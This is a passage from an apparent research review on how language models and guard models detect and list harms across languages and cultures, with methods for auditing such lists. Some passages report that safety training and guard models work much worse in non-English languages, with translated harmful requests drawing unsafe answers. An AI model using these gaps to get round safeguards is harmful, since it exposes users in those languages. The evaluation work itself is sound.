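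They tested five open systems in eleven languages. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, and three "guard" models, which developers build to screen requests to chatbots. Each system judged hateful messages that contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and harmless messages that looked hateful, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it.

For the classifier and the guard models, the table below gives the probability that the system scores a random hateful message higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The word list and the native speakers produced only yes-or-no labels, so each of their figures is the average of the share of hateful messages flagged and the share of harmless messages not flagged.

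| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

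In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless messages as hateful.

The guard models that performed better overall also varied more between languages. In nine of the languages, the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one, but Arabic and Hindi hardly improved. The gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 to 0.29, and for PolyGuard it was 0.33. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic messages, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, compared with 0.7% in English.

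Some difference between the best and worst languages will appear by chance. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and researchers tested 100 messages in each, the best and worst would still differ by about 9 percentage points on average. The large gaps here are much bigger than chance would produce. The large Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of the hateful messages in English and 77.1% in Hindi, a gap of 68.6 points. If it had treated all languages equally, chance would have produced a gap of about 23.5 points.

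An audit that looked at only one kind of error could get the order backwards. The word list flagged none of the harmless Hindi messages, which looks perfectly fair, but it also missed all the hateful ones because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the messages.

Sabadin and colleagues state two hypotheses, and most of what they predict remains untested:

- A system that recognises what a message does will separate harmful messages from harmless lookalikes about as well as native speakers in every language, while one that relies on wording will not. The researchers showed only that five existing systems fall short.
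- Among systems that separate the two well, those that recognise behaviour will vary less between languages. Nobody has tested this.

Testing them properly would require pairs in which the same message, such as "don't tell your mum about our chats", is sent once by an adult stranger and once by a sibling planning a surprise. The researchers found no public collection of such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language. All three researchers work for or advise a company that develops detectors of harmful behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

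The results do not fully support the conclusion that the five systems rely largely on wording, because a system that assessed what a message does, but processed Arabic poorly, would also score close to 0.5. The gaps between languages are real whatever the cause, although the guard models were not designed for this task.

### What chatbots leave out about Africa

For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) collected 112 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Ninety-six were stories about characters with one of twelve names, most chosen to suggest a South African community. The other 16 answered four questions about development, including "How should aid organisations work in African countries?"

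Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships, struggle for money and depend on their families' sacrifices. Schalk, whose name suggests an Afrikaner man, had a university bursary and a detailed plan for the year. If the same assumptions shape a model's list of risks, the list might include poverty for a lawyer in Lagos but omit the theft of her client files.

The development questions were closer to open elicitation because they let the chatbots raise any problem with aid. All four chatbots recommended local ownership and stronger local institutions. None of their answers examined whether aid can keep countries dependent on donors, a structural harm that African critics have long discussed. Dambisa Moyo's *Dead Aid*, a well-known book on this theme, came up in only one of the 16 answers, and only as an example of the debate. When asked how the "developed" and "underdeveloped"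 worlds differ, no chatbot mentioned the theory that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment.

McKenna and Tshuma call the study exploratory. They collected one answer per chatbot to each question and asked for advice or explanations, not harms. They also had no comparison, so the study can't show that these omissions are specific to Africa. If the chatbots were equally uncritical about aid to poor regions of the United States, the problem would be a general neglect of structural criticism.

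One example suggests that ChatGPT's default location for a character is easy to change. ChatGPT first put a character called Sioux McKenna in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When the real McKenna logged in and tried again, ChatGPT made the character a researcher in Makhanda, the South African city where McKenna works.

### What researchers have tested in other languages

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed research on AI safety in languages with little training data. They started with about 1,500 records and kept 50 studies. These cover how to train models to behave safely in such languages, how attackers get around that training, which tests exist and whether safe behaviour learned in English carries over to them. None of the review's four research questions is about which harms a model lists.

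The review also describes several tests for South and Southeast Asian languages but only three for African ones. Many tests are translated from English, and these tend to miss local harms. For example, Isa Inuwa-Dutse found that, in Hausa, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B described toxic local products as safe for people. A translated test would include this danger only if the English original mentioned those products.

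The review includes only studies published in English, so it may have missed local research. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) notes that researchers and practitioners in the global South often rely on safety filters designed in English, although their users mix languages and talk about local religion, politics and institutions.

### Can a tester find a harm that isn't in the taxonomy?

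Red-teaming means probing a model with inputs meant to draw out unsafe answers. Automated red-teaming now finds more weaknesses than people do on standard tests, and some researchers conclude that human testers are becoming unnecessary. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, objects that these tests only measure how thoroughly a method searches a fixed set of harm categories. If an English-speaking team left a harm out, a faster search of the same categories won't find it.

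Gaikwad's best precedent comes from cryptography, where academics used to judge a system by its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson found that almost none of the cash machine fraud he examined involved breaking the mathematics. Criminals exploited faulty installations and careless bank procedures, which the experts had not been studying. Allaham and colleagues have a similar worry about AI risk assessments, which rely heavily on experts in the global North.

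Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument:

1. An automated tester confined to an English-centred taxonomy finds local harms outside the West as often as local people do.
2. The harms that English tests miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
3. Systems for reporting AI incidents absorb harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

As a first check on the second point, Gaikwad gave a small Llama model 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages were unsafe. Every request came from an existing English collection, so every harm was already in the taxonomy. The result therefore shows that the model's safety training works less well in other languages, but not that any category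 is missing. The evidence is also weaker than 375 answers would normally provide, since they came from only 75 different requests and another model labelled them.

Better evidence of missing categories comes from a study of models that generate images. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, Karnataka and Punjab. More than 500 participants submitted about 26,000 harmful images and classified each one on a form with standard categories such as stereotypes, hate and sexual content. They could also choose "Other" and explain. Some of the harms they described there had no place on the form:

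- people wearing sandals into an Indian temple
- the Indian flag as a cover for a couch
- a child greeting an elder with a handshake instead of touching the elder's feet
- an "Ewe surgeon", from a West African ethnic group, who appeared as a white man operating on a sheep

(Whether all of these are harms, and to whom, is open to argument, but a tester who never hears about them can't have that argument.)

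About 21% of submissions from Ghana included something in the comment box, compared with only 0.3% of those from Nigeria. Yet participants at a workshop in Nigeria had called a picture of a cat's eye harmful because people there associate cats with witchcraft. A nearly empty "Other" box therefore doesn't prove that the categories fit.

The work of Choi and colleagues suggests that a team can find harms missing from its taxonomy before someone from the country concerned joins. A model with web search proposed *jeonse* fraud as a harm specific to South Korea, and it found the Turkish rule about bread. This doesn't refute Gaikwad's claim, which is about testers confined to the taxonomy, because the model was told to look beyond it. It is unknown how much such a search overlooks, because the native speakers chose from the model's suggestions instead of writing their own list.

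### Is "Western" the right label?

The cultural test results fit an American skew better than a Western one. Only the United States stands apart from the other countries. Frontier models averaged 48.3% for Germany, Spain and France together, and 47.4% for the six countries in Asia and the Middle East. They did better on South Korea than on any of the three European countries. The scenarios may not be equally difficult in every country, so small differences mean little.

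Countries outside the West also vary internally. According to *SANSKRITI* (2025), models answer questions about culture relatively well for Delhi and Maharashtra but struggle with Bihar, Jharkhand and north-eastern states such as Sikkim. They tend to do better on states with globally known cities. *Common to Whom?* (2026) concludes that everyday cultural knowledge in India is regional rather than national, and adds that religion, caste and city life may create further divisions within a region. A model could therefore list "Indian" harms that are familiar in Mumbai and miss those of a village in Jharkhand.

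How much people write online may matter more than which side of the divide they live on. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) contrasts Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little digital content, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large digital presence. The paper classifies 27% of the world's languages as "Invisible Giants", widely used in daily life but almost absent online. That percentage is doubtful because the paper counts a language as strong if it is above the median, yet its figures put 60% of languages above the median, and no more than half can be.

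Chinese models are another test of the label. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese participants. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, made only a slight difference. On one survey, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, but every model leaned further towards the Americans than that average did.

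*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models lean towards American values, and that neither prompts in Chinese nor cultural instructions brought them close to Chinese values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that DeepSeek often resembled American models, but that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, closely matched Chinese values. So a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its values. These studies did not ask models to list harms.

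### Does another language produce another list?

The language of a question can change how a model rates behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with four Western models on dilemmas about institutions. In Mandarin, DeepSeek rated the behaviour less acceptable than the Western models did, averaging 2.36 against 2.84. In English, the gap was about half as large, at 2.71 against 2.94. On dilemmas between individuals in Mandarin, DeepSeek's ratings were more lenient than those of the Western models. Content moderation in DeepSeek's Mandarin training is a likelier explanation than any general view of institutions, according to the paper.

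Whether models notice more in the local language depends on the country. Choi and colleagues ran their scenarios for seven countries in both English and the local language, and the overall scores were almost identical, at about 47.5%. Models scored 0.9 to 6.3 points higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. If the direction had nothing to do with region, these results would split so neatly by region only about once in 35 times.

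Choi and colleagues suggest that much of the explicit commentary on non-European customs is in English, for example in travel writing and area studies. This is plausible, because people rarely explain their own customs to one another. It also blurs the "Western" label again. A novel about Dhaka by a Bangladeshi writer in London is English-language writing published in the West, but it may describe dangers that would be missing from a travel guide. No one appears to have tested whether writing by emigrants and their children affects which harms models mention.

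No one seems to have measured how lists of harms change with the language of the question. An experiment would have to vary language and place separately. A researcher could describe the same fraud-detection software for Leeds and for Kano, in northern Nigeria, and ask a model in both English and Hausa what could go wrong. If harms specific to Kano appeared in both languages, naming the city would be enough to bring them up. If they appeared only in the English lists, an official who asked about Kano in Hausa would get a worse list than a visitor who asked in English.

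## How can the skew be measured?

An experiment like the one on Leeds and Kano needs a procedure that other people can repeat. An auditor who wants to know whether a model's lists are skewed could work in this order:

1. Choose several dozen scenarios of the kind people will use the model for.
2. Write several open prompts for each scenario that mean the same thing in different words.
3. Collect many lists from each model.
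4. Code every harm by its victim, its level (individual or structural), its place and its vividness.
5. Have at least two people code the same sample, and check how well they agree.
6. Compare the coded lists with at least two reference lists.
7. Calculate the uncertainty, treating answers that share a scenario, a prompt or a model as clusters and not as independent observations.

The scenarios should come from a source the auditor doesn't control, such as a random sample of a city's recent purchasing notices. An auditor who picks only scenarios with a harm that models tend to miss will find a skew in almost any model.

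The prompts also need careful wording. "What could go wrong if the city buys this software?" and "What problems might this software cause?" mean roughly the same thing, but "What risks does the city face?" steers the model toward harms to the city, such as lawsuits, instead of harms to claimants. Every prompt should specify the same number of harms, and each list should come from a new conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.

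### Changing one thing at a time

Some scenarios should come in pairs that differ only in the victim, the country or the cause of the harm. Here are three pairs for the invented city's fraud-detection software.

| What changes | One version | Other version | Harm to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | The software checks pensioners' claims | It checks recent migrants' claims | Wrongly flagged people lose income |
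| Country | The city is in Denmark | The city is in Senegal, with the same benefit rules | Wrongly flagged people lose income |
| Cause | A caseworker suspends flagged claims without reading the files | The system suspends flagged claims automatically | Tenants lose their homes |

Both versions should make the harm equally likely and equally bad without naming it. Suppose evictions appear in 78 of 100 lists about the careless caseworker and in 52 of 100 about the automatic rule, a difference of 26 percentage points. In a single pair, an odd phrase could explain that difference. But if the average over 40 such pairs is also about 26 points, the model lists a harm more often when someone is to blame for it. Comparing versions within a pair also cancels out whatever makes some plans easier to criticise than others.

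Pairs that differ by country are the hardest to write, because some harms should differ too. For example, *jeonse* fraud belongs in a list for Seoul but not in one for Leeds. The auditor should therefore write down in advance which harms belong in both lists, and spell out the relevant rules in the text. If the text doesn't mention whether tenants can appeal against eviction, a model's lists for Denmark and Senegal may reasonably reflect different laws.

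### Coding the harms

Coders need a "not stated" option for every property. If a model lists "data could leak", coders can't tell whether a thief or a careless procedure would cause the leak, or where the victims live. Without that option, they would have to guess, and the audit would partly measure their assumptions. Coders also shouldn't know which model or version of a scenario produced a list.

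Agreement between coders can look better than it is. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each code 100 harms as vivid or diffuse and agree on 90. If half of all their codes are "vivid", chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. But if 95% of their codes are "vivid", chance would produce only 9.5% disagreement, and alpha is about −0.05. In the second case, all 90 agreements are on "vivid", so the coders never agreed that a harm was diffuse.

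Coders can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, found that human coders often disagree about the same texts. If two careful people can't agree whether years of scam calls are vivid, the definition of "vivid" probably needs rewriting.

### Can a model do the coding?

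An audit with 40 scenarios, five prompts, ten lists per prompt and five harms per list produces 10,000 listed harms for each model. Coding them all by hand is expensive, so researchers often give the work to another model, which can be circular. Kilov and colleagues object that using models to judge one another's moral sensitivity is like "having the students mark each other's homework".

If an auditor asks a coding model whether a list is missing anything, the model may overlook the same harms as the model that wrote the list, because answering requires the ability being tested. This is less of a problem if the auditor asks whether the list mentions a specific harm, such as quarterly paperwork, because the model only has to recognise something a person has named. Auditors should therefore take the harms to look for from a human-made reference list and use models only for matching and classifying.

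Models can also share errors when they classify text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model may give high marks to clinical text containing errors that the whole GPT family fails to recognise. Switching to another developer's model doesn't fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped.

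A panel of models is less useful than it looks for the same reason. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.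 Neither study had models code harms, so the correlation in an audit could be higher or lower.

A sample coded by people can reveal and correct such errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking the errors for each class separately, because a good average can hide a bad result for one class. Suppose a model labels 60% of structural harms correctly and also labels 5% of individual harms as structural. If *s* is the true share of structural harms, the share it reports is

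reported share = 0.60 × *s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*)

Suppose a model that classifies the listed harms correctly labels 60% of the structural ones and wrongly labels 5% of the others as structural. If it labels 27% of all the harms as structural, the true share is (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 40%. An auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that the lists neglect structural harms much more than they do. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate method to account for both error rates, and allows them to differ between parts of the data. This matters when harms are compared by place, because a model may classify harms in Leeds more accurately than harms in Kano.

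*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts usually need to code only 5–10% of the material. That may be too little for rare classes. Five per cent of 10,000 harms is 500, and if only 4% of those are structural, the auditor would have just 20 examples from which to estimate the error rate for structural harms. The auditor should also choose the sample at random, so that the model's bias can be corrected. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a correction that works even when a model's labels are badly biased, if the researcher knows each item's chance of going to a human coder. Without a correction, replacing the model's labels with human ones for the sampled items leaves the bias in all the others.

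### Scoring harms by how often and how early they appear

Anthropologists analyse such lists with a method called free listing. They ask people to list everything they can think of in a category, such as kinds of fruit, plants that treat intestinal worms or things that displease the gods. They record the items and their order, and treat frequent and early items as more salient.

Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017), in *AnthroTools*, explain the usual score, Smith's salience index. In a list of *n* items, the item in position *k* scores

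(*n* − *k* + 1) / *n*

so the first item always scores 1 and the last scores 1/*n*. An item that is absent from a list scores 0. The index is the average over all the lists, including those where the item is absent.

An auditor could ask two models, four times each, to list five things that could go wrong with the fraud-detection software, then check which lists mention the quarterly paperwork.

| List | Position in model A's list | Score | Position in model B's list | Score |
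|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Absent | 0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.20 |

Paperwork scores 0.50 for model A and 0.20 for model B, although model B mentions it more often. An official who reads only the top three items would find it in half of model A's lists and none of model B's, but one who reads to the end would find it in all of model B's. Bimler and Uusküla (2021) point out in *Two Indices Are Better than One* that frequency and average position are separate indicators, which indices like Smith's combine. It is better to report both alongside the index. For paperwork, models A and B have frequencies of 75% and 100%, and average positions of 2.7 and 5 in the lists that mention it.

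An item's average score depends on whether lists that omit it are counted as zeros. In Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's invented data on fruit, only 2 of 20 people list peaches, but both put them near the top. The average score for peaches is 0.875 across those two lists and 0.0875 across all twenty. An auditor who left out the zeros would wrongly conclude that peaches were salient to the whole group.

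The index also depends on the length of the list. A harm in third place scores 0.60 in a list of five and 0.90 in a list of twenty, so the early items would appear more salient for a model that writes longer lists. Every prompt should therefore ask for the same number of harms. When coders treat two items in a list as one harm, counting only the first mention keeps the score from exceeding the maximum of 1. For example, if a model lists "eviction" first and "homelessness" second in a list of five, adding their scores would give 1.8.

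An index of 0.50 based on four lists is very uncertain. *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores* (Major-Smith and Purzycki, 2025) recommends drawing many new samples from the lists at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the index each time. The spread of these values shows how much the index might change in another sample. The same method gives an uncertainty range for the difference between two harms or two models.

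A model might not list the harms it says are most important, so asking it directly would be quicker but could give a different answer. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with summaries. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise documents in anything from 200 words down to 10, and recorded which information remained as the summaries got shorter. Each model kept almost the same information when the test was repeated (an average correlation of 0.98). But the models' ratings of how important that information was had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what they kept. The documents were mostly scientific, so the figure may differ for harms, but the method would carry over well. An auditor could ask for ten harms, then five, then one, and see which are dropped first.

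### Comparing the lists with a reference

The same people should code the reference list and the model's lists, using the same definitions. Otherwise, a difference between them may only reflect different categories. Total variation distance then measures how much the shares of harms in each category differ between the reference and the model's lists, but it can't show whether a particular harm is missing. To check for missing harms, the auditor needs coverage, the share of reference harms that the model lists.

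Coverage depends on whether the auditor pools the lists. Suppose the reference contains the six harms from the fraud-detection example, and each of a model's lists includes two of them, but not always the same two. Forty lists together might cover all six, while the average list covers a third. The official will usually see only one list, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

### How much would more sampling find?

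Forty lists may still not contain everything a model would eventually mention. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, because some species are too rare to turn up in the first few traps. Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009), in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*, describe an estimate called Chao1, which uses the rarest species seen so far to estimate how many remain unseen:

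estimated total = observed total + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

Here *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If many species have been seen only once, others have probably not been seen yet.

Suppose 40 lists of five harms contain 200 mentions of 18 different harms. Six harms appear once and three appear twice. The estimated total is

18 + 6² / (2 × 3) = 24

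so more sampling would probably find at least six more harms. A related formula from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking gives the chance that the next mention will be new. It is *f*₁ divided by the number of mentions, or 6/200, which is 3%.

A variant called Chao2 suits lists better because it treats each list as a single sample, as an ecologist would treat a trap or a plot of land. In one example from Chao and colleagues, researchers found 33 ant species in 18 forest plots, eight in only one plot and five in exactly two. The estimated total was 39, and finding the rest would have taken another 62 plots. For the 40 lists, Chao2 also gives about 24 harms. By the same paper's formulas, the auditor would need about 36 more lists to find 90% of them and about 165 more to find them all, so most auditors should settle for 90%.

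These estimates are minimums, and they depend heavily on what counts as one harm. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, stresses that researchers outside ecology have to decide what corresponds to a species. If the coders mistake three unusual descriptions of familiar harms for new harms, the observed total rises from 18 to 21, *f*₁ from six to nine, and the estimate from 24 to 34.5.

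More importantly, the estimate only covers harms that the model would list if the auditor kept asking in the same way. Suppose a model gives the same five harms every time. None of them appears only once, so the estimated number of unseen harms is zero, even though the model may never mention the relatives in Senegal and Bangladesh. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt have yet to be found, and makes the same qualification that the estimate excludes any pieces its sampling could never find.

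### Did the model know about the missing harm?

When a harm never appears, the auditor needs to find out whether the model lacks knowledge of it or has that knowledge but leaves the harm out. Asking a follow-up question can distinguish these cases.

*Physical-Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a small pilot study from 2026, gave eight models everyday requests with a hidden danger. In one, a user plans to move a tall, full freezer alone by tipping it onto a corner, but asks only how long to wait before switching it back on. If the model didn't mention that the freezer could topple onto the user, it got a follow-up asking whether anything could go wrong or be unsafe. Four other models judged the answers against a written description of the danger. These are the results for five of the eight models, where 1 means that every judge credited every answer.

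| Model | First answer | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

The models could therefore supply most of what they had first left out, with one clear exception, which was an explanation rather than a danger. When a user described letting steam from a wallpaper stripper puff over one hand, nearly all the models warned about burns, at least after the follow-up. Few explained that steam burns so badly because it releases extra heat as it condenses on the skin. The judges credited that explanation in 9% of first answers and 12% after the follow-up. Asking again helps little when a model can't supply the explanation, although a strict scoring rule may also partly explain the low figures.

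The study had only 12 dangerous scenarios, all written by one author, and no comparison with humans. It also tested whether models interrupt an unrelated task to warn the user, whereas in an audit of lists the user has already asked about harms. The auditor therefore needs two different follow-ups. In the first, the auditor asks "What else could go wrong?" in the same conversation. In the second, called cued elicitation, the auditor starts a new conversation, names the harm and asks whether the plan could cause it.

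Models may agree with whatever the auditor suggests, so the second follow-up should also name some harms that the plan could not plausibly cause. As a similar precaution, the pilot study included two scenarios that sounded dangerous but were safe. Here are some invented results for the city's software, as percentages of conversations.

| Harm | In the first list | After "What else?" | Accepted when named |
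|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly paperwork | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| Relatives abroad receive less money | 0% | 2% | 90% |
| Claimants lose the bus passes that come with their benefits | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| The software damages claimants' phones (implausible) | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The model recognizes the paperwork as a harm and often mentions it with a little prompting. It also recognizes that relatives abroad could suffer, but asking for a longer list hardly makes it mention them more often. It accepts the loss of bus passes little more often than the implausible harm, damage to phones, so it probably lacks the information that this city links the passes to benefits. The city could fix this by adding the rule to the description. If the model had accepted the damage to phones 90% of the time, its answers about the other harms would be uninformative.

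### Why a stable list can still be skewed

The two studies by Kilov and his colleagues reached different conclusions about whether models can pick out what matters morally in a cluttered description. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared models with lay people and reached a pessimistic conclusion, while the more optimistic results in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) came from comparing each model only with itself.

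The 2025 comparison gave lay people an advantage. In the first experiment, Kilov and colleagues collected four to six lay answers to each scenario, picked the best one, and compared it with each model's first answer. They recruited lay people for the cluttered scenarios in the same way. On those scenarios, the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.35 below the lay answers on the study's scale, which means it would win about 41% of direct comparisons. That deficit is modest given that the lay answers were hand-picked. Professional philosophers also did no better than lay people, so the judges may not have been rewarding expertise.

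The 2026 study needed no judges because it used software to measure how similar the lists were. All eight models' lists kept much the same content. The study's benchmark, MORPH-1K, combines moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty with four social settings, from personal relationships to society at large. To check that the measure could detect failure, Kilov and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model. In several conditions, its lists for the same scenario were no more alike than other models' lists for unrelated scenarios.

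So the measure can detect a model that clutter confuses, but not one with a constant blind spot. A simple measure of overlap shows why:

overlap = (harms in both lists) / (harms in either list)

Number the six harms of the fraud-detection software from 1 to 6, and ask two models for lists with and without irrelevant details.

| Model | List without clutter | List with clutter | Overlap | Coverage of the six harms |
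|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 3/3 = 100% | 50% |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4/6 = 67% | 83% |

A stability score can't detect harms that a model always omits. Model C never lists harms 2, 4 and 5 but gets a perfect score, while model D misses only one harm each time, but a different one, and scores worse. The score compares a model's lists with each other, so a harm missing from both lists can't affect it, whether the comparison counts shared harms or uses software to measure similarity of meaning. Spangher and colleagues make the more general point that a rule can be consistent by being wrong in the same way every time.

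The 2026 study relies on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on uncluttered scenarios. But one of those comparisons, the first experiment of 2025, mostly covered relationships between individuals, so it can't show that models notice how a benefits rule affects 50,000 people.

Stability tests are still useful in an audit because they show how much a list changes when nothing important in the prompt has changed. If adding a sentence about the weather changes how often evictions appear by five points, a 26-point difference between the careless caseworker and the automatic rule is convincing, but a six-point difference would not be.

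### How many independent answers are there?

An audit with 40 scenarios and 50 lists for each has 2,000 lists per model, but lists about the same scenario tend to resemble one another. The formula that Kohli used for judges also works here. If the lists within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3 for whether they mention a structural harm, the 2,000 lists are worth

2,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 127

independent ones. Suppose 40% of them mention a structural harm. Treating all 2,000 as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, but the true margin is between 8 and 9.

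Collecting more lists about the same scenarios adds little information. Going from 50 to 100 lists for each of 40 scenarios gives 4,000 lists, but they are only as informative as 130 independent ones. The same number of lists spread over 80 scenarios, with 50 for each, would be as informative as 255 independent ones.

An auditor can get realistic margins of error by drawing random samples of whole scenarios, keeping all the lists for each scenario together. The pilot study on hidden dangers did this with its 12 scenarios. Grok 4.3's score of 0.41 had an uncertainty range of 0.21 to 0.61, whereas treating its 48 answers as independent would have given roughly 0.27 to 0.55. Prompts need to be sampled the same way, because five paraphrases are only a small sample of the ways an official might ask.

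Lists from the same model are also clustered, and different models may omit the same harms. If nine models' omissions were as strongly correlated as the errors of Kohli's nine judges, testing all nine would reveal little more about models in general than testing two unrelated ones. An auditor with few models should therefore report each model's results separately. An auditor who has to choose between 50 more lists per scenario and 40 more scenarios should add the scenarios.

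## Where do the skews come from, and what widens the list?

An audit can show that a model omits a harm, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Four causes are plausible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | What an auditor would see if it were right | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People rarely write about the harm | The model omits it both before and after instruction tuning | Train on different text |
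| The model gives the most typical answer | The harm turns up in longer lists or after many attempts | Ask for more harms, more often |
| Instruction tuning discourages some answers | The model lists the harm before tuning and omits it afterwards | Change the tuning |
| Nothing in the question points to the people harmed | The harm turns up when the question covers each affected group in turn | Supply the groups |

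A skew can have more than one cause. If a model never mentions the relatives in Senegal and Bangladesh, that may be both because few people write about them and because the question mentioned only the city.

### Risk perception in ordinary text

People's writing reflects what they fear. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) measured how closely in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. They collected the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, such as vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. People rated each source on how risky it was and on nine psychometric scales, such as dread. The researchers then looked up each source's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a word's meaning, which a computer learns from how people use the word. They used a regression on those numbers to predict the average risk ratings of sources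 that were not used to fit it.

| Information used for the prediction | Variance in risk ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Text embeddings (BERT) | 67.7% |
| Text embeddings (GloVe) | 71.9% |
| Free associations | 74.9% |
| GloVe and free associations | 79.4% |
| The nine psychometric ratings | 81.8% |
| Psychometric ratings and free associations | 91.0% |

Patterns of word use therefore contain most of the information needed to predict how risky people think something is. A language model could learn people's sense of risk from these patterns, but the result doesn't prove that it does, because the regression used human ratings to identify which patterns mattered. The researchers also supplied every item to be rated, so the result isn't evidence about which risks a model would list unprompted.

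The free associations are the closest thing in the study to a list. They come from a project in which people see a word and write down whatever comes to mind. They predicted the ratings slightly better than any single text embedding, although the embeddings were trained on about 100,000 times as much material. People's first associations seem to be very informative about what they fear.

If the training text causes the skews, different text should help, and models that Allaham and Diakopoulos trained on news articles did produce lists much closer to the news. But newspapers report homicide far more than disease, so a model trained on them may replace one slant with another. Also, a city official can choose a model but usually can't retrain one.

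### Do models converge on the same answers?

A model may have learned about many harms and still keep giving the same few. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that models do this with open questions in general. They gathered about 26,000 such questions, 15% of which involved brainstorming, from real conversations with a chatbot. For 100 of the questions, they collected 50 answers from each of 25 models and compared the answers' embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two texts with the same embedding and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

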